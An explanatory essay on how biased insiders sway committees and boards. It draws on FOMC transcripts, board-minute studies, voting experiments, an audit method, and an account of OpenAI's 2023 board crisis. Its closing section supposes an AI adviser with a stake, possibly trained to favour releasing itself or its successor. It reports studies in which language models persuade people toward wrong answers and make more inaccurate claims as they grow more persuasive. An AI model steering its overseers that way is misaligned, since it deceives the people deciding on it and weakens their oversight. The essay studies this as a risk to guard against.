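With a record of what each member wanted, researchers can estimate whose wishes the decision followed. In *How Monetary Policy Is Made* (2023), Howes, Dordal i Carreras and colleagues did this for 268 FOMC meetings between 1966 and 1990. When the chair wanted a change one percentage point larger, the committee's decision was more than 0.8 points larger. The figure was about half that for the other governors and lower still for the regional presidents. Howes and colleagues say this confirms earlier work by Chappell, McGregor and Vermilyea on the chair's power.

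However, a chair who guesses well what the committee will accept and proposes that would get the same score as one who imposes his own view. Another governor who always agrees with a powerful chair will also look influential in the scores.

The same transcripts suggest why so few members dissent. A member who wanted a rate a full percentage point away from the committee's choice was only about six percentage points more likely to dissent. Members who did dissent seem to have lost influence, since the link between their wishes and the decision was almost 20% weaker for each dissent in the previous four meetings. Howes and colleagues think the chair was punishing dissenters. But they acknowledge that the loss of influence may have come first, with members dissenting only once they could see the committee moving away from them.

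### Boards that rarely vote no

Company boards almost never open their minutes to researchers, but Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach (2013), in *What do boards really do?*, got access to the minutes of 11 companies in which the Israeli government held a large stake. According to an earlier version of the study (Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach, 2011), the minutes were uncensored and recorded what each person said. They covered a year at each company, with 155 board meetings and 247 board committee meetings in total.

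The directors made 1,422 decisions. They disagreed with the chief executive, wholly or partly, in 2.5% of cases, and they split their votes in 3.3%. On 99% of issues, management gave them only one option.

The boards were more active than those numbers suggest. They asked for more information on 8% of issues, and changed the proposal or took some initiative of their own on about as many. In 63% of meetings, they did at least one of these things or voted against the chief executive. A board that sends weak proposals back for more work may never need to vote them down, and a sensible chief executive doesn't bring a proposal she expects to lose. Anyone who wants to judge a committee from its records should therefore count the questions, amendments and alternatives as well as the votes.

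The minutes also contained information that no public source revealed, including that the board had forced out at least two chief executives.

Unlike at most companies, ministers appoint the directors of these companies, though Schwartz-Ziv and Weisbach found that the boards resembled those of listed companies in size and composition. The minutes cover only what happened in meetings, which is a more serious limitation for detecting sway. If the chief executive, who attended nearly every meeting, had settled a matter with three directors the night before, the minutes would show a short discussion and a unanimous vote.

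### What members do when others will read the record

The discovery of the FOMC transcripts created a natural experiment. Members had spoken freely before November 1993, but afterwards they knew that the public would eventually read the transcripts. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Hansen and colleagues compared the four years before the change with the four years after it for the 19 people who were members at the time. In the part of the meeting where members debated what to do, they spoke 30% more words and quoted 45% more numbers after the change, but made 16% fewer separate statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members were apparently reading out prepared speeches instead of arguing with each other.

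The economy and the way staff edited the transcripts also changed in those years, so Hansen and colleagues looked at whether newer members, who had more of a reputation to build, reacted more strongly than members with long careers at the Federal Reserve. They did. When members took turns describing the economy, the newer ones brought more figures and covered a wider range of topics, which suggests they had prepared more. In the debate about what to do, they made fewer statements, asked fewer questions and used less of the language that usually goes with dissent. They also voiced less dissent on a direct measure, but that result was not statistically significant.

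To weigh the better preparation against the greater conformity, Hansen and colleagues measured how often the topics a member raised came up later in colleagues' remarks. Newer members became more influential by this measure, including with Greenspan, so Hansen and colleagues conclude that preparation mattered at least as much as conformity. This is reasonable, but the measure tracks what members talked about, not whether they set better interest rates.

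Publication may also have led members to voice some disagreements in private instead. The former governor Laurence Meyer recalled that the chair used to visit each governor in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Calomiris (2020) argues that members now negotiate embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. From 1957 to 2013, governors dissented 208 times and regional presidents 241 times. But of the 76 dissents between 1994 and 2013, only four came from governors. The governors work in the same building as the chair, so he can easily win them over in private. However, the US president nominates the governors, while the regional banks appoint their own presidents, so the two groups may also have wanted different things.

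### An experiment on openness

*How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* (Fehrler and Hughes, 2015) tested openness with 132 students in Zurich. In each round, a two-member committee chose whether to keep or change the status quo, and a change needed both votes. Each member had a one-in-four chance of knowing the right answer. Members who didn't know it had a clue that was right 55% of the time. An observer then estimated how likely each member was to have known the answer, and members earned more money the higher this estimate was.

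| What the observer could see | Wrong decisions | Wrong when the status quo was best | Wrong when the change was best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the committee's decision | 27% | 28% | 26% |
| The decision and each member's vote | 31% | 16% | 46% |
| The decision, the votes and the discussion | 33% | 16% | 51% |

About half of members' claims to be well informed were lies when the observer could read the discussion, compared with fewer than 1% when both the discussion and the votes were secret. Openness therefore made it hard for members to know whose advice to trust. When one member knew that the change was right and the other had a weak clue against it, pairs who talked and voted in secret always chose correctly, but fully open pairs chose wrongly 45% of the time.

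In the table, openness also cut the share of wrongful changes from 28% to 16%, because two members who can't agree keep the status quo. A panel worried mainly about approving something dangerous might welcome this, but it could get similar protection by requiring more votes for approval, without giving members a reason to lie to each other.

Keeping the record secret helps only if members believe it will stay secret. In *Committee Decision-Making under the Threat of Leaks* (Fehrler and Hahn, 2020), a committee of three experts advised on projects that could benefit one group and harm another. When any expert could leak what the others had shared, the experts shared less, and good projects failed more often than under reliable secrecy. The results were about as bad as with full openness.

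### Public or secret votes with one biased insider

None of the committee members in Fehrler and Hughes's study wanted a particular decision. *Public versus Secret Voting in Committees* (Mattozzi and Nakaguma, 2022) reports an experiment with 216 students in Bologna in which members did have a preference. Committees of three chose between two colours, one of which was correct. Each member had a 50% chance of knowing which, and anyone could abstain. All three earned 10 points if the committee chose correctly. Each member also had a favourite colour and earned a bonus if the committee chose it, whether or not it was correct. The bonus was 1 point in some sessions and 14 in others.

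To imitate the effect on a member's reputation, the experimenters paid 9 points for a correct vote in the "public" sessions and 1 point in the "secret" ones. The committees chose correctly this often:

| Bonus for the favourite colour | Public voting | Secret voting |
|---|---|---|
| 14 points | 78% | 66% |
| 1 point | 84% | 85% |
| 1 point, last five rounds only | 77% | 89% |

With the large bonus, a member who knows that her favourite is wrong is in the same position as a biased insider. If her vote decides the result, voting for her favourite earns her 14 points, while voting correctly earns her 11 in secret and 19 in public. Such members voted correctly 41% of the time in secret and 79% in public.

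With the small bonus, the members who knew the answer nearly always voted for it, so the others did best by abstaining. Half of the uninformed members abstained when votes were secret, but only 22% did when votes were public and abstaining did nothing for their reputation.

A committee with one biased insider combines these two situations. The insider has a large stake and knows the facts, which is a reason to make his vote public. A public vote will restrain him only if the truth comes out while he still cares about his reputation, and if he values his reputation more than the approval. A founder who will be rich if the product launches may not mind looking wrong in five years.

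Secret votes protect the other members from pressure. Mattozzi and Nakaguma cite three theoretical papers in which public votes make a committee more vulnerable to special interests, since an outsider who wants to buy or punish a vote has to know how the member voted. The members' small stakes also seem to favour secrecy, but this is a weaker reason. In the experiment, secrecy helped because uninformed members left the decision to honest experts. If the insider is the only expert, the other members' abstentions give him more power.

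The committee could therefore publish the insider's vote and reasons under his name, and only the totals for everyone else. In a small committee, this gives the other members little privacy, because a unanimous total reveals how everybody voted. If most members have large stakes, as on a panel of industry representatives, publishing every member's vote is better. If the insider has no vote, publishing votes doesn't restrain him, so the committee should instead keep a dated record of his factual claims and predictions.

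Members' pre-ballots need more protection, because members will stop writing down honest doubts if the insider might read them. Someone outside the committee, with no ties to the insider, should hold the pre-ballots and tell members in advance who will see them and when. A long delay before publication may not be enough, given how FOMC members reacted to a five-year delay. None of these studies tested a sealed record that only an auditor reads, but such a record should cause less conformity than publication.

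### Auditing a year of votes

Suppose a panel has five voting members and an insider who presents the proposals but doesn't vote. The panel decides 12 proposals a year, and each member writes a pre-ballot before each discussion. By the end of the year, the auditor has 60 pre-ballots to compare with the matching final votes. In 55 cases, the member voted as planned. In the other five, the member changed her vote towards what the insider wanted.

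If nothing in the meetings favoured the insider, a changed vote would be as likely to move away from him as towards him. The chance that all five would move towards him is then

(1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%

The 55 unchanged pairs don't enter the calculation, because they say nothing about direction. Other results are less or more striking:

| Votes that changed | Moved towards the insider | Chance of at least this many by luck |
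|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 4 | 19% |
| 5 | 5 | 3% |
| 10 | 8 | 5% |
| 10 | 9 | 1% |

The auditor has to check three things before relying on the 3%. If 40 of the 60 pre-ballots opposed the insider, more votes could move towards him than away. A member changing her mind at random would then move his way two times in three, and all five would do so 13% of the time. The calculation also assumes the five changes were independent. If they all happened in one meeting, where members may have followed each other, they are closer to a single change, which would go the insider's way half the time. Finally, an organisation that audits 20 committees has a 47% chance of seeing at least one result like this by luck.

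An auditor can just as easily miss real influence. If each changed vote has an 80% chance of going the insider's way, all five will do so only 33% of the time. One unremarkable year is therefore not enough to rule out influence, and the auditor should combine several years before drawing a conclusion.

The audit also misses any influence the insider had before the pre-ballot. If members write it after reading his file and taking his phone calls, their first recorded opinion may already reflect his views. If they also note how they would vote before opening the file, as suggested in the section on briefing, the auditor can tell whether opinions changed during the reading or during the meeting.

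### Telling influence from error

Even a clear result shows only that members moved towards the insider, not whether they should have. Imagine two panels with identical sets of 60 pairs. On one, the insider informed the panel by pointing out that five members had misread a table of doses. On the other, he swayed it by leaving out a failed trial. The audit would give the same result for both panels, because the pairs contain no information about whether the proposals were any good.

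The outcomes of the committee's decisions can help show whether it was swayed. Suppose members changed five votes after hearing the insider, each on a different proposal, and all five proposals passed. If members who change their minds after hearing good evidence are right 80% of the time, the chance that three or more of the proposals will turn out badly is only 6%. If the insider misled them and they are right just 40% of the time, the chance is 68%. Three or more bad outcomes would therefore be strong evidence of sway. These accuracy rates are assumptions, and an auditor would have to estimate the actual ones.

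Outcomes can take years to appear, as with the drug withdrawals described in the section on voting. A rejected proposal usually has no outcome at all, so checking outcomes is much better at detecting the influence of an insider who wants approvals than of one who wants to block a rival.

A second panel can show sooner whether the insider swayed the committee. Its members decide the same proposals without meeting the insider, using a file prepared from the underlying data by someone with no stake in the decision. Assigning members to the two panels by lot prevents anyone from deliberately making one panel stricter.

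A single disagreement between the panels means little. Two honest panels of five, whose members are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, will disagree on 27% of proposals, or about three of the 12. But honest disagreements should go in each direction about equally often. If the panels disagree five times, the chance that the insider's panel is the more favourable one every time is again about 3%, and this time the comparison is with a fair presentation.

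Running a second panel on every proposal would double the work, so a committee might do it for a random three or four a year and add up the results over time. It could also give the second panel old proposals whose outcomes the auditor knows but the members don't. The auditor could then see whether the insider's panel was more favourable and which panel was right.

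## What happened at OpenAI's board, 2022 to 2026

On November 16, 2023, four of the six directors of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI signed a document dismissing Sam Altman as chief executive. Within days he had his job back, and three of the four had lost their seats. The directors said Altman hadn't been candid with them. But they had relied on a file that one of his colleagues compiled in secret, so either Altman or the colleague may have swayed the board.

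Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a rival AI company, sued OpenAI in 2024, alleging that it had abandoned its charitable purpose. The lawsuit produced sworn testimony from most of the people involved, along with text messages and internal documents. Few boards have left such a full record, but hardly any of the witnesses were neutral. Two have since founded rival companies, two had lost their board seats, and Altman's job was at stake.

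### Who sat on the board

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, held two of the six board seats. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, held a third. The other three directors didn't work for the company. Adam D'Angelo runs the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner was an AI policy expert at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley was a technology entrepreneur. These three independent directors and Sutskever signed the dismissal, as Field reported in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (2026). Four is the smallest majority of six, so any one of them could have blocked it by refusing to sign.

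The board could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors, but nearly all of OpenAI's staff had moved into a for-profit business it set up in 2018, according to Fortune (2023), and they could leave if they disliked the board's decision. McCauley testified that the structure also needed the company's leaders to keep the board informed, Piedmont Exedra reported. She wasn't at the office often enough to find things out for herself; Sutskever recalled seeing her there about as often as the board met.

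### What the directors say Altman kept from them

The most specific claim concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a press account, Altman told the board in the winter of 2022 that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" changes. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. Microsoft had also tested GPT-4 in India without the committee's permission, and Altman didn't tell the board about the test.

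If the first claim is accurate, Altman falsely assured the directors about safety, and they could have discovered this by asking for the committee's written decision. But a press account is weaker evidence than testimony, because nobody can question its sources. The judge in Musk's case kept a Wall Street Journal article about the firing out of the trial for a similar reason. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) treated the article as hearsay because none of the trial witnesses had written it. The Indian test is also harder to judge than a false statement, because the judgment depends on when Altman found out about the test.

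Directors also complained about not being informed. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about the release of ChatGPT "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so she had reasons to favour his side. Directors were surprised to learn that Altman personally owned OpenAI's $175 million startup fund. Altman said he didn't benefit from it.

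In a 2024 interview, Toner accused Altman of repeated dishonesty and said he had given the board innocuous explanations for years (Fortune, 2024). At the trial, she testified that the board dismissed him for a "pattern of behavior" involving his honesty and his resistance to oversight, rather than for any single reason (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). McCauley testified that the directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what he told them.

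A pattern of incidents can justify a dismissal even if no single incident does, but outsiders can't easily assess the pattern. Readers of a list of an executive's worst statements can't tell how many other statements the executive made. That number matters less for claims about safety approvals, because a board can't tolerate even a few false ones.

### The model and the legal department

The best-supported account of a false statement about safety comes from Mira Murati, who was then OpenAI's chief technology officer but wasn't on its board of directors. An internal panel, the deployment safety board, reviewed new models before release. Toner testified that the panel's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Lopatto, 2026).

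In a video deposition shown to the jury on May 6, 2026, Murati testified that Altman had told her the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go through this panel. When a lawyer asked whether she understood Altman to be telling the truth, she said no. She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's were "not the same thing". She had the panel review the model as a precaution, Peters reported in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words* (2026).

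The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, since lawyers asked Sutskever about that model when questioning him about the same episode. If so, the court heard two incompatible versions of what happened next. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, and asked an expert on nonprofits for an opinion based on that assumption. But Murati, who was there, testified that the panel did review the model. Sutskever said he didn't know whether it had. In 2023 he had thought he knew whether Altman supported the review, but he later realised that his knowledge was second-hand.

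Murati heard Altman's statement herself and checked it with Kwon, its supposed source, so her account is stronger evidence than the GPT-4 story. It doesn't show whether Altman lied or misunderstood Kwon. Murati called the difference between Altman's and Kwon's accounts "misalignment" and described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related". Her single question to Kwon kept the model from skipping its review, whatever Altman intended.

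### The conversations about Toner's seat

In October 2023, Toner published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised its competitor Anthropic. Sutskever thought this was close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director. He testified that he had talked privately with at least one other director, Altman, about asking her to leave the board, and that he had supported the idea at one point.

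What Altman told the other directors is less certain. Toner said in 2024 that Altman had lied to them to push her off the board. McCauley testified that he had misreported her view on removing Toner, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026). If he did, he was using the trick described in the section on private lobbying, where an insider invents a colleague's support. McCauley knows best what her view was, but the best evidence of how Altman described it would be an account from the director he spoke to.

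Directors can properly discuss in private whether a colleague should leave, as long as they report each other's views accurately. But Toner's seat mattered, because if a supporter of Altman had replaced her, the vote to dismiss him a few weeks later would probably have been three to three. The other three could still have dismissed him by three votes to two if nobody had replaced her.

### A secret file about the chief executive

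Meanwhile, Sutskever had been talking to the independent directors about Altman. In his October 2025 deposition, he said they had asked him to collect supporting screenshots, and he thought the request had most likely come from D'Angelo. He wrote a 52-page memo, which he opened by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against each other. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati.

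Sutskever believed that the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley in a disappearing email because he was worried about leaks. He didn't send it to Altman because he thought that if Altman learned of the discussions, he would "find a way to make them disappear".

Sutskever was an insider too. He knew much more about the company's daily work than the independent directors did, and he had a stake in the outcome. He owned shares in OpenAI, and one of the memo's complaints was that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. He was therefore a party to the dispute, and he also wrote the file and was one of the four people who voted on it. At the time of his deposition he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and believed the company was probably paying his legal fees.

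### How far anyone checked the memo

OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever whether he had spoken to the people who could have confirmed his accusations:

| Accusation | Where Sutskever got it | Who could have confirmed it | Did he ask them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman misreported the legal department's view of the safety review | Murati | Jason Kwon | No |
| Altman had lost an earlier job for similar behaviour | Murati, apparently relaying an account by another executive, Brad Lightcap | Lightcap | No |
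| Altman retaliated against Murati for her feedback | Murati | Diane Yoon, who had attended their meetings | No |

Sutskever said it hadn't occurred to him to speak to the people named in the memo, and that he had fully believed Murati. He had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", although no new facts had changed his view. In the memo he had suggested the directors talk to several other people, but he didn't know whether they had. He called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience.

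The independent directors did more than read the memo. Toner testified that their own conversations with Murati had been a significant factor in the decision, and they also had their own experience of Altman. However, talking to Murati wasn't an independent check on a memo based largely on what she had said. Suppose a director thinks an accusation is as likely to be true as false, and that each witness is right 80% of the time. If two independent witnesses both confirm it, the chance that it is true is

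0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 = 94%

If the second witness is only repeating the first, the chance is still 80%.

Murati also testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive. If so, the memo's main source disagreed with its author about what the board should do. The directors needed to know this before they voted, because they were about to make her interim chief executive.

Some of her complaints were well documented. In a document dated September 30, 2022, she wrote that "constant panic" at OpenAI caused chaos, and she asked Altman to bring his concerns to her directly. According to Field, she apparently shared the document with him. The document is good evidence that she was unhappy with his management a year before the firing, but not that he deceived the board.

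The directors had difficulty deciding how much to check, because Kwon and Lightcap worked for Altman and a question to either could have alerted him. But they could have hired an outside lawyer to interview a few witnesses in confidence, leaving Altman until last. That might have taken only a week or two, and the directors would have had examples ready when employees asked why they had acted.

### How Altman returned

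The board announced that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no examples. McCauley testified that she and other directors soon heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and describing an "evil coup".

Murati testified that she pressed the directors for a fuller justification because she feared the company would fall apart. Toner remembered her as "remarkably passive" and uninterested in telling her team that she had contributed to the decision. According to Toner, Murati was waiting to see which side would win, and didn't want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the dismissal. Toner said Murati didn't realize that her own support would have helped to do that.

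The text messages support parts of both accounts. Murati and Altman exchanged 78 texts in 14 hours that weekend. In one, she told him that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons" he couldn't be chief executive, so they had given her some explanation. She also told him what the board was planning, including its choice of a new chief executive. The directors may not have known that Murati, whom they had put in charge, was keeping Altman informed.

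Microsoft, a major investor, offered to hire OpenAI's employees to work under Altman. More than 750 of them signed a letter threatening to accept, Murati first. Sutskever also signed, and testified that he had changed sides to try to save the company from destruction. He also recalled a brief discussion of a merger with Anthropic, which ended because of practical obstacles.

By then the directors were choosing between Altman and a company with hardly any staff, rather than between Altman and another chief executive. As discussed in the section on agendas, people can accept almost anything if the alternative is bad enough. The directors' decision to give in therefore shows how much power the employees and Microsoft had, but is weak evidence of whether Altman had been honest.

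### Altman's answers and the law firm's review

Altman testified on May 12, 2026, that he disagreed with the witnesses who portrayed him as dishonest and believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". When Molo asked whether he always told the truth, he said he was sure there had been times in his life when he hadn't, according to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026). Altman's lawyers later complained that Molo's questions were "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations", Tech Brew reported. Earlier, when The Verge asked Altman why the board had lost trust in him, he said that was a better question for the directors.

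After Altman's return, two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. OpenAI announced the main findings in March 2024. The firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust, not to concerns about product safety. It found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct didn't require his removal. It also found that the board had not conducted a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to respond before dismissing him.

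The last finding fits Sutskever's testimony about how little he had checked. The others are harder to assess because the company's summary doesn't give the evidence for each accusation. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence but was too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

The jury heard almost nothing about the review. Musk asked the judge to exclude it, arguing that OpenAI had disclosed it selectively. The judge let witnesses say that OpenAI had consulted lawyers, but not that a prominent firm had conducted an independent investigation. She wrote that testing that claim would require a "mini-trial" on the investigation.

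### What the jury decided

Michigan Public (2026) reported that on May 18, 2026, a nine-member advisory jury deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, and that the judge accepted the finding. The time limit, which was three years according to Fortune (2026), applied to both of his claims: that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust and that its leaders had unjustly enriched themselves. Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and promised to appeal, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

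The verdict didn't settle whether Altman had been candid with his board. Musk's claims concerned OpenAI's charitable purpose, not the reasons for Altman's dismissal, and the jurors didn't rule on their merits. Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported the judge's remark during the trial that the case came down to whom the jurors would believe, but they could decide it without saying whom they believed about the events of 2023.

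### Briefing, agenda, private contact and record

The briefing problems are the best documented. The directors relied on Altman for news about safety reviews, and then on Sutskever and Murati for evidence about Altman. In both cases they could have gone to the original source. If the board had always required the reviewing panel's signed decision with each reported safety approval, it would have caught the claim of three approvals when there was only one. A similar rule for accusations would have required Kwon's answer to be attached to the accusation about the legal department.

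The agenda mattered mainly because of its timing. Sutskever had considered Altman's removal for at least a year, but it hadn't seemed feasible. He testified that he had been waiting for most of the board to be "not obviously friendly" with Altman, which happened after several directors left in quick succession. His waiting meant that the directors didn't choose when to consider the question, and a board with empty seats made a decision that a full one might not have made. Waiting for a favourable majority is ordinary politics and doesn't make his evidence false.

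Both sides relied on private conversations. Altman and Sutskever discussed Toner's seat without her, and Sutskever and the independent directors discussed Altman's job without him. The directors' secrecy is easier to defend because they must be able to discuss a chief executive in his absence, but they can do that without keeping the accusations from him until after they vote.

Much of the record survived by luck. Sutskever tried to send a memo that would disappear, but copies survived and one became a court exhibit. Without Musk's lawsuit, the public might never have learned how Murati checked Altman's statement, or that Sutskever did little to check what Murati said. The directors would have had a stronger case if they had kept a dated list of what Altman told them, with a correction next to each statement that turned out to be wrong.

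The directors might have dismissed Altman even if their file had been complete and accurate, so this evidence doesn't prove that either man swayed the board. One case also can't show how often insiders sway boards. OpenAI's board became famous because its decision collapsed in public and a billionaire sued. When an insider quietly gets what he wants from a board, there is usually no lawsuit, and so no testimony about how he did it.

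## When the persuasive party is an AI system

A committee's best-informed adviser may now be an AI system. It can draft the file, answer members' questions and argue for a decision, and it can read all the evidence when part-time members can read only a few pages. To count as an insider, it must also have a stake in the outcome. Its instructions may give it one, for example if a company seeking approval sets the system up to argue for approval. Training could also give a system its own preference, which matters most when a committee is deciding whether to release that system or its successor.

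### Persuasion towards right and wrong answers

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, with people paid to persuade. In the main experiment, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two answer choices per question and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. The rest chatted with Claude or with a person who earned money for steering them to an assigned answer, which was wrong about half the time.

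Quiz takers gave the assigned answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human persuader. When the assigned answer was wrong, they gave it 45.7% and 35.4% of the time. The table shows how this affected their accuracy. The last column calculates how often a majority of five such people would be right if each chatted separately and their errors were independent:

| Persuader | One person is right | A majority of five is right |
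|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 84% |
| Claude, arguing for the right answer | 82% | 96% |
| Claude, arguing for the wrong answer | 55% | 59% |
| Paid person, arguing for the right answer | 78% | 93% |
| Paid person, arguing for the wrong answer | 62% | 72% |

If Claude is equally likely to argue for either answer, one person is right 69% of the time, about as often as without Claude. But the accuracy of a committee of five falls from 84% to 78%. The real figure would probably be below 78%, because the same model is likely to mislead all five members on the same questions.

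Claude began the quiz about 13 points ahead of the human persuaders, but its lead shrank by about one point per question, mainly because people became harder to mislead. After people had confidently rejected one of Claude's wrong answers, they followed it 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. Rejecting a human persuader's wrong answer had no such effect. Committee members may not get the same protection, since an error in a toxicology file is much harder to catch than one in a general knowledge quiz.

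The result also depends on the model. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive overall than the people in the first experiment, although it was better at promoting wrong answers. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found similar disagreement among earlier studies and traced much of it to differences in context.

### What makes a model persuasive

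*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest study of the subject, in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models for an average of nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, and the researchers compared their final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

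Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point. Training made more difference than tailoring. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, similar in size but trained differently, were 3.5 points apart. With extra training for persuasion, a small model that anyone can download matched the weaker version, so a committee can't assume that only the leading companies' systems are persuasive.

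More persuasive models were often less accurate. When researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. In the average set-up, a conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate. In the most persuasive set-ups, a conversation contained 22.1, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate.

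People apparently responded to the number of claims a model made, and models that made more claims also made more mistakes. The false claims themselves don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, since telling a model to make things up didn't make it more persuasive.

A 200-word written message had about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. So an AI system may still have much of its influence over a committee that reads its file but never talks to it.

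### Debaters and professional fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models against much stronger human opponents, in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policy issues, were paid to research them for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. The AI still moved people further:

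| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Most of the AI's lead came from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Volume also fits the 2025 result better than Liu and colleagues' suggestion that Claude won by sounding certain, because the AI in the newer study used fewer words such as "completely" than the human persuaders did.

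People were poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt that the persuader had lied. If committee members are no better at this, they can't rely on their impression of an AI adviser's honesty and will have to check its claims.

Most of the effect faded with time. In the 2025 study, about 40% of it remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers did, but when participants had another chance to donate four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect. This decay does little to protect a committee that votes the same afternoon as the briefing.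 Waiting a month might weaken a slanted argument's influence, but members might also forget the parts that were true.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from members of the public who had short text conversations about issues they didn't have to decide. Committee members know more and are responsible for the result. In the 2026 study, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, so knowledge reduced the lead only a little. Experts can also be influenced, as when the medical-school reviewers changed nearly half of their scores. But nobody has yet measured how far an AI adviser can move an expert committee, and these figures may not apply to one.

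### Three AI agents and one person

An AI system can also appear as several advisers at once. In *Understanding Compliance and Conversion Dynamics in Multi-Agent Collectives* (Lee and Lee, 2026), 127 people discussed two statements with three AI agents. One statement was about a fact, such as whether koalas are bears, and the other was about a matter of opinion, such as whether customers must always tip. For some participants, all three agents disagreed with them throughout. For others, one agent disagreed and two agreed. For the rest, a lone dissenting agent won over the other two during the discussion.

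Participants rated their opinion on a 100-point scale before the discussion and after each of its four rounds. On the factual statements, they responded as follows (the changes in opinion are averages over the four rounds, calculated from Lee and Lee's statistical model):

| Agents that disagreed with the participant | Change in opinion, in either direction | Net move towards the disagreeing agents | Participants who changed sides at least once |
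|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 31 points | 12 points | 46% |
| One | 24 points | 13 points | 26% |
| One, then two, then three | 18 points | 3 points | 37% |

On matters of opinion, the average change was about 11 points in every version, and only about one participant in ten changed sides.

Lee and Lee's experiment doesn't show that three AI agents win more people over than one does. The net move towards the agents was about the same with one dissenting agent as with three, and the differences between versions of the experiment in net movement and in changes of side could easily be due to chance. Lee and Lee emphasise that three united agents produced the largest changes on factual questions, but those changes include moves away from the agents as well as towards them.

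Nobody questioned the participants again later, so the study can't show whether a lone AI dissenter has a delayed effect, as Moscovici claimed human minorities do. Participants didn't report more genuine changes of mind in one version than in another. Some who faced three united agents thought the agreement looked scripted. That suspicion is sensible, because agreement among three copies of one model is closer to one opinion than to three independent ones.

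### One AI system in a human group

AI can also help a group reach a better decision. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 138 groups of three working on a hidden profile, with facts about three job candidates scattered among the members. Two-thirds of the groups had an AI facilitator, which did not know which candidate was best. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and suggested alternatives when the group seemed to agree too soon.

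All three members chose the best candidate in 56.5% of groups with an AI facilitator and 32.6% of groups without one. The result was the same whether the AI wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. But when it wrote to the whole group, members shared 2.3 of the six privately held facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 without a facilitator. Private messages did not reliably increase the number of facts shared.

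Some of the improvement may have come from greater agreement rather than better judgment. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to be unanimous. Still, the experiment shows that running a discussion gives a system a lot of influence, even when it doesn't know the answer. Córdova and colleagues did not test an AI facilitator with a stake in the result, which would have the powers of a biased chair.

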